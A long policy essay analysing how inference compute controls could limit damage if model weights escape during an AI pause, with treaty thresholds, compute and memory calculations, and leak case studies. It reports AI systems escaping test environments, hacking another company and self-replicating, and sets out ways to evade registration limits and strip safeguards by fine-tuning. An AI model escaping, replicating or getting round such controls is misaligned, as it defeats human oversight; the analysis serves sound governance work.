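# Inference compute controls as a backstop when model weights escape an AI pause

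## Why a pause on AI development depends on keeping model weights secure

A pause on AI development is an agreement to stop or cap the building of more capable AI systems. Proposed agreements usually limit training, the computation that produces an AI model, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. But an existing model is a file, and a limit on training doesn't stop someone who copies that file from running the model on a small fraction of the hardware used to make it. Inference compute controls would restrict the running of models. In a pause, they would be a backstop, meant to limit the damage if the first protection, keeping the file secure, fails.

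### Weights, training and inference

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, measures how badly the model predicts it, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Inference means running the finished model without changing its weights. The computer combines the weights with a user's text to produce a reply one token (roughly three quarters of an English word) at a time.

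Training a frontier model takes far more chips and money than running one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts training at 10,000 or 100,000 chips and running the model at "only a few". RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights from theft, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent per thousand tokens for inference. Those models are old now and the figures have changed, but the gap is still large.

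By copying the weights, a thief with no data centre or research staff can get the product of a training run he could never have carried out. The computing power, training data and researchers' improvements to the method all shape the weights, which hold that investment in what *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models while they serve users, calls "compact, executable form". According to RAND, someone who has the weights needs only inference hardware and the model's architecture, the plan of how its numbers fit together, to use them freely. Many employees know the architecture, and an outsider can perhaps infer it from the weights themselves. Barnett puts the file size of the top models whose weights anyone can download at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive.

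Rules about AI computing can be written using two units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that can perform about 990 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement described below rates an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware.

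### A pause on paper

The most detailed draft agreement for a pause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and includes fifteen articles of treaty text. The table below lists its main limits. The last column gives the time that 16 H100s would need to reach each limit, on the draft's assumptions that the chips use 8-bit arithmetic and do useful work half the time.

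| Activity | Rule in the draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight | Up to 7.3 days |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | More than 2 years |
| Further training of a finished model above 10^23 FLOP | Ban | More than 73 days |
| Owning a cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared, monitored facilities | |
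| Inference on existing models | Permitted | |

For the middle band, the treaty text requires written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, although the accompanying commentary describes reporting without approval. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that all the numbers are first guesses.

The draft sets its registration threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. Owners of larger clusters must declare their chips and accept monitoring. A cluster at the threshold cost around $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares it to what a well-funded university lab owns. Scher and colleagues chose the threshold with training in mind. A violator with 16 chips would need two years to reach the banned level, which they consider impractical, and a much lower threshold would cover hobbyists and be harder to enforce.

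Nobody monitors what chips below the threshold are doing. That is tolerable as long as the models people can run on them are harmless enough, which the draft assumes. It lets current AI services continue. By its count, 50 to 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Because the weights of many of these models are already public, the draft does not try to prevent their use, only large modifications to them.

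The assumption fails if somebody has trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. Scher and colleagues concede that governance would then have to cover inference as well as training, with more invasive measures. Barnett thinks it very likely that such a model would fit on an unmonitored cluster. Inspectors enforcing a training ban have to find a few large concentrations of chips, but to enforce a ban on running a particular model, they have to account for every place it might run. The pause can therefore leave small clusters alone only while the weights of dangerous models are secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) recommends confining the weights to a handful of data centres under very strong security, because this "may be the only chance to monitor inference".

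### How weights get out

Weights have escaped when someone the regime has not authorised holds them. Security specialists worry most about theft by a foreign state. RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways of attacking a developer, and attackers have already used most of them against other targets. Defending against the best-resourced states is much harder than defending against ordinary criminals. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk on data centres and weights, the specialist Thiergart (2025) gave an informal guess that most frontier labs were then around the second or third of RAND's five security levels. The third level corresponds roughly to defending against criminal syndicates and insiders, and only the fifth is meant to withstand a state that has made the lab a priority target.

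Insiders don't need that sophistication because they already have access. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, though they disagreed on much else. A pause might well increase this risk, because it would leave some engineers out of work and others convinced that the rules are wrong. Weights can also leak from people who received them legitimately. When RAND wrote in 2024, this had already happened to one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably to two.

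Publication is the simplest way for weights to escape. A company or government inside the agreement could post its weights online because it believes in open research or wants to make the agreement unworkable. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Chinese developers in particular have embraced publishing weights. Nobody can recall weights once they are published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that hosting sites can deter casual users by taking a model down, but that motivated users will find a copy somebody stored or reposted.

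Finally, a model might copy its own weights out, without any human stealing them. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked another AI company. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes escapes from internal testing at both OpenAI and Anthropic. But a model can act on outside computers while its weights stay on the developer's machines. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes this from full escape, which it classes as still hypothetical, though perhaps near. There is some experimental evidence that full escape is near. In simplified tests with some security steps removed, Anthropic found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from end to end, according to *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate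 Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026).

Distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one, is a separate problem from escaped weights. In September 2026, American agencies accused six Chinese firms of using it on a large scale to extract capabilities from American models (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). A cap on training still constrains distillation because the imitator has to train a model, but it doesn't constrain the use of escaped weights, which are already trained.

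A worse problem for a pause is that the other parties may never learn whether a model's weights have escaped. Barnett points out that ordinary training spreads copies of a model across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. A developer could keep a secret copy much more easily than an outside spy could steal one. Even a state that deletes a dangerous model as promised has no known way to prove it to its rivals, a problem Barnett calls unsolved. The rivals' suspicion could strain the agreement even if no copy had escaped.

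### What an escape does to a pause

Without a pause, a stolen model loses its value quickly because developers keep publishing better ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights are published, trailed the best closed ones by less than a year, so a thief gains only some months. During a pause, if nobody may train a better model, the best existing model stays the best, and the developers of open models may not catch up with it either. A thief who steals it on the first day still has a model close to the frontier five years later, and can use it without the monitoring that every law-abiding user accepts.

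Someone who obtains the weights can also use the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse certain requests and monitor how customers use them, but the monitoring ends once the weights leave their control. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples, can often remove safeguards. The draft agreement would do little to prevent this, because it bans further training of finished models only above 10^23 FLOP and requires no report below 10^22 FLOP. The owner of 16 H100s could therefore run them for a full week on each attempt without reporting it.

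The third harm concerns the purpose of the pause. The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year as researchers find better methods, by a factor of three according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Their 16 H100s can do about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which GPT-4 was the first model to exceed, would take them 20 years. After two years of threefold progress, a run of equal quality would need about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same chips could finish it in a little over two years. Threefold is at the low end of estimates. Barnett cites some of up to sixtyfold a year, and one year at that rate would cut the original 20-year run to four months.

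For this reason the draft restricts research on AI methods as well as training. Enforcing this restriction relies on few people being able to do such research, thousands or tens of thousands by the draft's estimate, so that governments can interview and keep track of them. If the weights of a model that can do the research itself escape, governments can't interview the model and may not know where it is, and whoever holds the weights can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were clearly capable enough for this to matter. A year later Barnett listed the race among AI companies to automate their own research as one of the trends that may end the opportunity for restraint. It is uncertain how far automated research can get without large clusters for experiments, and much of the case for inference controls depends on the answer.

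Barnett argues that avoiding training a dangerous model is far easier than containing it afterwards. If a pause begins early enough, escaped weights are a minor problem and inference compute controls hardly matter. But if it begins after someone has trained a model that is dangerous to run, or one that can do AI research, those controls may be most of the protection that remains.

### The proposed controls, and whom they would have to stop

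One proposal is to limit inference hardware. Authorities would extend registration and monitoring from large clusters to any cluster able to run the dangerous model, and restrict sales of the chips these clusters use.

A second measure would tie the weights to particular machines. The developer would encrypt them so that only chips approved by the developer or an authority could decrypt and run them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists models that run only on specific hardware among its measures against proliferation, because a thief without the hardware could not easily use the stolen weights. The encryption has to be in place before the theft, and it does not protect weights that got out unencrypted.

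The third is know-your-customer rules, an idea borrowed from banking. These would require cloud companies to identify who is renting their computing power, so that someone who has escaped weights but no chips could not secretly rent some.

How much inference compute controls achieve depends on who has the weights. A small group, meaning a handful of people, can afford at most 16 H100-equivalents, owned or rented, which keeps it under the draft's registration threshold. A company or criminal organisation can pay for hundreds or thousands of chips, but it has to buy, smuggle or rent them while governments are watching for this. A state outside the agreement, or one secretly breaking it, may have tens of thousands of chips in its own data centres and can keep inspectors out. Whoever has the weights need not have stolen them. A small group could never steal them from a well-defended lab, but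 it can download weights that a state stole and somebody later posted.

How much the holder uses the model also matters. The scale of use can be measured by the number of copies running at once and the number of tokens they produce per day. A copy is one running instance with its own task, and a single set of weights loaded into memory can serve many copies in parallel. One copy writing 50 tokens a second produces about 4.3 million tokens a day, or over three million English words, which is more than a person could read in that time. A thousand copies at that speed produce 4.3 billion tokens. Someone who wants advice on a single crime needs part of one copy's capacity for an afternoon, while someone who wants to defraud a whole country or replace the staff of a research lab needs thousands of copies running day and night. Hardware limits therefore constrain large-scale uses much more than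 small ones.

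## Calculation: how far a few chips go with a stolen model

Two standard approximations show how much less compute it takes to run a model than to train it. In them, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data.

- Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP.
- Inference takes about 2 × N FLOP per token.

To process a token, the computer multiplies each weight by some number and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per weight. In training, the computer does the same and then works backwards through the model to find how changing each weight would have improved the prediction. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one, so training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Both counts leave out the work of relating a token to the text before it, so they are too low for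 very long texts.

The compute used to train on D tokens would therefore generate 6ND / 2N = 3D tokens. N cancels, so the ratio is the same for large and small models. If a developer trained a model on 30 trillion tokens, a thief could generate a billion tokens with about 1/90,000 of the training compute.

N is often much smaller than the total number of weights. Many large models are mixtures of experts. Most of their weights sit in separate blocks called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. Engineers call the weights used for a token the active parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which has 47 billion weights and uses 13 billion per token. It needs as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 13 billion weights, but the computer must keep all 47 billion in memory.

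### A worked example

Suppose someone steals a model the size of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026. K3 is only an example of size here, since anyone can download it. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how language models are built, K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and 896 experts, and uses 104 billion weights and 16 experts for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed the number of training tokens, according to 腾讯科技's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese guide to the model. The 30 trillion tokens used below are an assumption. Halving that number would halve the compute needed for training and leave the compute needed for inference unchanged.

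Training takes 6 × 104 billion × 30 trillion, or about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Sixteen H100s can do 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision if they are never idle. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If they do useful work 40% of the time, the training run would take about 94 years, or about 37 on the draft agreement's more generous assumptions (8-bit arithmetic, 50% useful work).

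Inference usually keeps chips less busy, so we assume 20% utilization. The 16 chips could then in principle process about 15,000 tokens a second, or 1.3 billion a day. If each copy of the model writes 50 tokens a second around the clock, they could run about 300 copies.

The count of 300 copies assumes that they only write. A copy working through documents reads far more than it writes, and reading a token takes about as much compute as writing one unless the computer can reuse earlier work. If each copy reads four tokens for every token it writes, the same chips can run about 60 copies.

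The table repeats the calculation for larger holders, with chip numbers picked as examples.

| Holder | H100s | Time to train the model | Tokens per day, at most | Copies writing 50 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | 16 | 94 years | 1.3 billion | 300 |
| Company or criminal organisation | 1,000 | 18 months | 82 billion | 19,000 |
| State | 50,000 | 11 days | 4.1 trillion | 950,000 |

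Stolen weights save the small group a century of computing, but they save the state less than two weeks. A state might still want the weights badly, mainly for the data and research that went into them.

The example is probably not far in size from the best closed models either. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, often much less. His statement appears in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's training data.

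### Why memory lowers the estimate

The figure of 1.3 billion tokens is based on the assumption that arithmetic is the bottleneck, but in inference the bottleneck is usually memory. A chip has to fetch each weight from memory before it can multiply by it. An H100 can fetch about 3.35 terabytes per second, so 16 can fetch about 54. To write one token for one copy, they have to fetch 104 billion weights, or 58 gigabytes in a compact format of 4.5 bits per weight. The fetching takes about a thousandth of a second and the arithmetic about an eightieth of that, so the chips would be almost idle if they ran only one copy.

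Operators get around this by batching: the chips write one token for each of many copies at the same time, so each weight they fetch serves every copy that needs it. This works less well for a mixture of experts, because different copies need different experts. With 300 copies, nearly all 896 experts are in use at every step, so the chips have to fetch essentially the whole model each time. In the compact format the model takes up 1.56 terabytes, which 16 H100s can fetch at most 34 times a second. Each copy can therefore write at most 34 tokens a second, and the daily total falls to about 0.9 billion tokens. This is still optimistic, because it ignores delays between chips and the record each copy keeps of the text it has already processed.

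A worse problem for the small group is that the model doesn't fit in its chips' memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 have 1,280 gigabytes. Developers usually train with 16 bits per weight. Quantisation stores the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but lowers quality somewhat. The 4.5 bits per weight in the table below are four bits for the weight itself plus its share of the scaling factors stored for each group of weights.

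| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H100s needed to hold them | Fits in 1,280 gigabytes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.56 terabytes | 70 | No |
| 8 | 2.78 terabytes | 35 | No |
| 4.5 | 1.56 terabytes | 20 | No |
| 3 | 1.04 terabytes | 14 | Yes |

At 4.5 bits, the weights alone exceed the group's memory by 280 gigabytes. At 3 bits, about 240 gigabytes are left for the copies' records of their text. K3 keeps these records small because, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, only 24 of its 93 layers store more as the text gets longer. If each copy needs 2 gigabytes (another assumption), there is room for 120 copies. The chips can read the 3-bit model from memory about 50 times a second, so the copies can produce at most about half a billion tokens a day in total. Quantisation also makes the model somewhat worse.

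The group could also keep some of the model's experts in the computer's ordinary memory, which is cheap, and move them to the chips when a token needs them. The connection between ordinary memory and the chips is much slower than the chips' own memory, so this would be too slow for a business serving thousands of customers. It might be fast enough for someone who wants a few long answers and can wait overnight.

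So memory cuts the small group's output by perhaps a factor of three, and by more if real machines fall well short of their specifications, as they usually do. Half a billion tokens a day is still about 400 million English words, so the basic contrast with training remains.

### The memory limit of April 2026

The draft agreement originally measured clusters by computing power alone. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) added a second test. Owners would also have to register a cluster if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory built into AI chips), which is the total for 16 H100s.

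MIRI aimed to stop distributed training, in which an evader spreads one training run over many small clusters connected over the internet. The draft already prohibited this, because its definition of a cluster includes any chips networked to work together. But an inspector who found one of the small clusters would have trouble proving it was part of anything bigger. A MIRI researcher built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments on distributed training. In the simulations, the memory limit nearly doubled the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forced the evader to use five times as many sites.

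The limit also affects inference, although MIRI proposed it only with training in mind. Computing power is a poor measure of how well a chip runs large models. Nvidia's H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100 but has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. Under the original rule, a small group could have kept 16 H200s without registering, while the new rule allows nine. Those 16 would have had 2.26 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the stolen model at 4.5 bits per weight with plenty of room left over.

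The difference is greater for the H20, which Nvidia designed for China under American export rules. It is slow at arithmetic but has 96 gigabytes of memory and a faster memory connection than the H100. By computing power, 107 H20s count as no more than 16 H100s, but together they have over 10 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the model at full 16-bit precision. The memory limit lowers the number of H20s allowed from 107 to 13.

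But an evader can get around the limit more easily for inference than for training. In distributed training, the sites have to keep exchanging corrections to what may be trillions of weights. To run a model, one site can hold the first half of its layers and a second site the other half, and the first site then sends the second a few thousand numbers for each token. At 8,000 two-byte numbers per token, 6,000 tokens a second would need less than 0.8 gigabits per second, which a good office connection can carry. The draft automatically treats separate machines as one cluster only if they are connected at more than 25 gigabits per second. Sending the data back and forth would slow down each copy of the model, but the chips could work on other copies in the meantime. Splitting a model this way would still be a violation, and inspectors would have the same trouble proving it as with distributed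 training, except that they would be looking for two sites instead of thousands.

The limit also doesn't stop anyone from running somewhat smaller models. A model with one trillion weights takes up about 560 gigabytes at 4.5 bits per weight, which fits on eight H100s. If a model of that size is dangerous to run, regulators would have to set the memory limit well below 1,280 gigabytes, and the limit would start to apply to ordinary workstations and university labs.

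### Retraining the stolen model

Training the stolen model takes 6 × 104 billion FLOP per token, so a run below the draft's reporting limit of 10^22 FLOP can cover about 16 billion tokens. That is 12 billion words, or 120,000 books of 100,000 words each. Removing the model's safeguards takes far less training. Ten thousand sample answers of a thousand tokens each total 10 million tokens, and the training computation would take 16 H100s about a quarter of an hour.

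Memory is again the tighter constraint. To adjust all the weights, the computer has to store a correction for each one, along with running averages of earlier corrections and other intermediate results. Tencent Tech (腾讯科技) puts the total for a model of K3's size at tens of terabytes. A 16-chip cluster can't hold that much in its own memory.

The usual workaround is to freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. This takes far less memory. It also takes about a third less arithmetic, because the computer no longer calculates updates for the frozen weights. The unreported run could then cover 24 billion tokens. The method is good enough for removing refusals or teaching the model a narrow skill, but it is less clear how much general ability it could add.

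A thief would not file reports in any case. With 16 unmonitored H100s, he can train for as long as he likes, and at 40% utilisation the chips perform 2 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, twice the draft's cap on further training of a finished model. The FLOP limits constrain only people whose chips are inspected, so the thief is limited only by how many chips he can own without anyone noticing.

### Ord's argument that stolen weights will matter less

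Ord (2025) took a more optimistic view in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, arguing that inference scaling could make stolen weights less valuable. Inference scaling means getting better results from the same weights by using more compute on each task, for example by letting the model reason at length in writing before it answers.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, started from reports that the leading labs had gained little from making pretraining runs much bigger than GPT-4's. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) If pretraining stays at that level while the inference compute used for each task grows a hundredfold, a thief saves only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling about fourfold a year as chips and methods improved. He still has to pay for inference, which will be most of his total cost if he uses the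 model on anything like the scale of a leading AI company.

Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing the two kinds of compute, counted in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

The 0.7 is a rough middle value between 0.5 and 1. Earlier research found that ten times more inference compute often improved results as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining compute, which is 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude.

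By this rule, a tenfold cut in inference per task is equivalent to cutting pretraining compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. The stolen model, pretrained with 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, would perform like one pretrained with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Ord cites an estimate that language model pretraining compute grew about fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024. At that pace, a tenfold cut sets the thief back roughly one year, and a hundredfold cut roughly two. That seems a small benefit from a control that would be very hard to enforce.

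The rule also works in the other direction, which is a problem for the draft's cap on training. In Ord's example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, the draft's limit, gets 10,000 times the usual inference compute and performs like one trained with almost 10^27. Ord adds that many methods of inference scaling stop helping well before that point, though labs were quickly finding better ones. The gains also vary a lot by task and are largest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

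The holder also decides what to give up when chips are scarce. Someone with a tenth of the chips can still use the full amount of compute on each task and do a tenth as many tasks. A small group with one hard problem loses nothing at first. If a task normally takes a million tokens, half a billion tokens a day is 500 times what the group needs. The cut hurts a holder with thousands of tasks to do at once. If each task comes to need 100 times as many tokens, the 300 copies in the example do only as much work as three did before. This calculation does not estimate how many copies a particular crime or research project requires.

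The same applies to Ord's point about the thief's total costs. By the 3D formula, the stolen model has to process 90 trillion tokens before inference has used as much compute as training. The state with 50,000 chips reaches that total in about three weeks, and the small group in 187 years. Large holders may also find inference capacity scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports estimates that world demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold.

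The argument also depends on when a lab runs its extra inference. Ord distinguishes scaling inference during deployment, when customers use the model, from scaling it during training. In training, a lab can have a model reason at great length, keep the best results and train the next model to produce them directly. A thief who copies the new model's weights then gets the benefit of that inference without having to run it.

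### Had pretraining stalled?

Ord's premise looked reasonable in early 2025, and we can now test it with better evidence. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using loss to decide how fast AI development should go.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). GPT-4's loss was about 0.91 (overfeed.news, 2026, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*), which corresponds to a typical probability of 40% for the correct token. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to 47%.

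Nearly all of that improvement is recent. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Other ways of fitting the trend put the acceleration at four to ten times. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees hardly any pretraining gain in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

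So Ord was roughly right about OpenAI when he wrote, and for about a year afterwards. Raschka's title is too strong for those years, though it fits 2026 well. The stall may have been partly OpenAI's own problem. Anthropic published its losses in December, but it measured them on different text, so the numbers can't be compared with OpenAI's. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for the first Claude in March 2023 to 0.279 in mid-2024, stayed there until at least February 2025, and was 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2.

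People disagree about what caused the break in OpenAI's trend. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem, and then applied the accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. If so, the fast decline is a period of catching up and needn't continue. According to thezvi, Ord himself suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but adds that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text. The cause hardly matters to a thief, because unless the measurement is badly wrong, stealing the weights of a late 2026 model gets him much better pretraining than stealing those of a 2025 model.

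It is less clear whether pretraining compute has also started growing again. Raschka would like to see the same graph plotted against training FLOP, which OpenAI has not published. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that better methods explain much of the progress. If so, Ord's premise about compute may have been more accurate than his picture of models stuck near GPT-4's level. But the value of stolen weights depends on how good the model is, regardless of how much compute the developer used to train it.

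A thief also gets the benefit of training done after pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and a program strengthens whatever led to success. The table below lists the loss of several OpenAI models alongside their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The figures come from 机器之心's account of Kaplan's article.

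| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the capability score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. Some of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, so a thief would get that part by stealing them. The rest came from letting the models write more tokens before answering, and a thief would have to supply the compute for those. Nobody outside the labs can separate the two contributions very well. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that inference scaling, heavier reinforcement learning and models that reason in writing all arrived within the same few months. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues for the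 claim in its title. If it is right, most of the gains are in the weights.

METR has since offered a hypothesis that makes the separation even harder. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a METR research note of 5 December, which had less review than METR's full reports. The note proposes that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, and that progress in this skill can raise test scores even when pretraining hardly improves. Training puts that skill into the weights, so a thief would get a model that uses long reasoning well, and a limit on his chips would restrict only how much reasoning he can run.

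## Observation: what happened when weights became available outside the developer

Calculations give an upper limit on what a few chips can do with a stolen model, but they don't show how much trouble the holder would have in practice. Leaks and open releases give some evidence of that difficulty. In each case below, people outside the developer got the weights and ran them on whatever hardware they had, and nobody controlled what they did. The evidence is imperfect, mainly because most of these people had help that a thief would not get.

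### The LLaMA and miqu leaks

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The files then spread over BitTorrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another without a central server.

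On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary MacBook at 4 bits per weight. Within days hobbyists had the model running on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, though it took about ten seconds per token. The largest LLaMA model took up about 40 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so it fitted on two 24-gigabyte gaming graphics cards.

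Meta tried to recall the weights by sending takedown requests to GitHub and Hugging Face, the main sites for sharing code and models, and the sites removed some copies. But the files stayed available through BitTorrent, which has no central host to send a request to. After Meta published Llama 2 in July 2023 for almost anyone to download, it had little reason to pursue copies of the older model.

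The second leak came in January 2024, when an anonymous Hugging Face user uploaded miqu, a model with 70 billion weights. A few days later Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The files were already quantised and in the format that llama.cpp reads, so anyone with two gaming cards could run miqu on the day it appeared. Mistral had watermarked this copy, which can help a developer find the leaker but doesn't stop anyone from using the model. Mensch only suggested crediting Mistral, and did not demand that the uploader remove the files.

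These two cases fit RAND's 2024 count of leaked models. Neither model was dangerous merely to run, so the leaks are weak evidence of how much harm escaped weights can do. The one serious attempt at recall failed, and hardware delayed people by days at most. But both models were small. K3, the example in the calculations above, has 40 times as many weights as miqu.

Break-ins are harder to learn from than leaks of this kind, because a state that had stolen weights would keep quiet about it. The lack of reported thefts is therefore only weak evidence that none has happened. In October 2026, according to eSecurity Planet, the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion and said no model weights were exposed.

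### Kimi K3 on its first day

No model as large as today's best has leaked publicly, and the nearest substitute is Moonshot's open release of K3. Moonshot launched K3 as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that day that the files total 1.56 terabytes. Downloading them takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second.

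Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that K3 trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models on sale. The gap varied by test. On Moonshot's model card, K3 scored 93.5% on graduate-level science questions, slightly above Fable 5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder set of expert questions, K3 scored 43.5% without tools and Fable 5 scored 53.3%.

Other companies could run K3 from the first day, even though its design was too different from earlier models for existing software to handle. The developers of vLLM, a widely used free program for running models on servers, announced support in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). The developers of SGLang, a rival program, did the same in LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), which also covers software for further training with reinforcement learning. Google Cloud published instructions for its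 customers. Moonshot itself had so few chips that it had to pause new subscriptions, according to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

The K3 release doesn't show how long a thief would need to get a stolen model running. Five days before the release, vLLM described how Moonshot had contributed code for one of the hardest parts, and how approved partners were already testing the software. *Kimi K3 from day zero*, by Umans AI, describes a small provider that served K3 from the first day without a partnership, but even that provider could build on this public work. The leaks don't show how long a thief would need either, because Meta had published LLaMA's design and the code to run it, and miqu arrived ready to use. None of the three cases involves a thief who has the weights of a model with an unpublished design and must write the software to run it.

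That work might take a skilled team weeks, but this is a guess, and it could go faster. After Moonshot published the code for one part of K3, an outside programmer rewrote it to run faster on H100s, and the vLLM team tested and adapted his version within a day. Moonshot also reports that an early version of K3 did most of its team's work on kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A thief could use any good public model for the same kind of work. Missing software would therefore probably delay a competent holder but not stop one.

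### The smallest machines that run K3

According to vLLM, K3 "can barely fit" on one machine with eight B300s, Nvidia chips with 288 gigabytes of memory each. It can also run on eight of AMD's MI355X chips, but it needs at least 16 B200s, which have less memory. Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 chips with fast connections between them. The cloud company Hyperstack says this is for efficiency, because large, tightly connected groups of chips produce tokens more cheaply. That saving matters to a company selling tokens but hardly matters to someone who wants to use stolen weights.

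K3 also runs on older chips. vLLM doesn't list H100s for it, but Hyperstack published a guide to running it on 32 of them, which together rent for $64 an hour.

Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, worked out the costs for customers of the cloud company DigitalOcean. Eight AMD MI350X chips rent for about $38 an hour, or $27,800 a month, which a small group could afford. They can handle about 40 requests at once if each uses K3's full context of a million tokens, and about 600 if the requests are short. The registration threshold would not stop the group because the chips would be in somebody else's registered data centre, so only the cloud company's checks on its customers could stop it.

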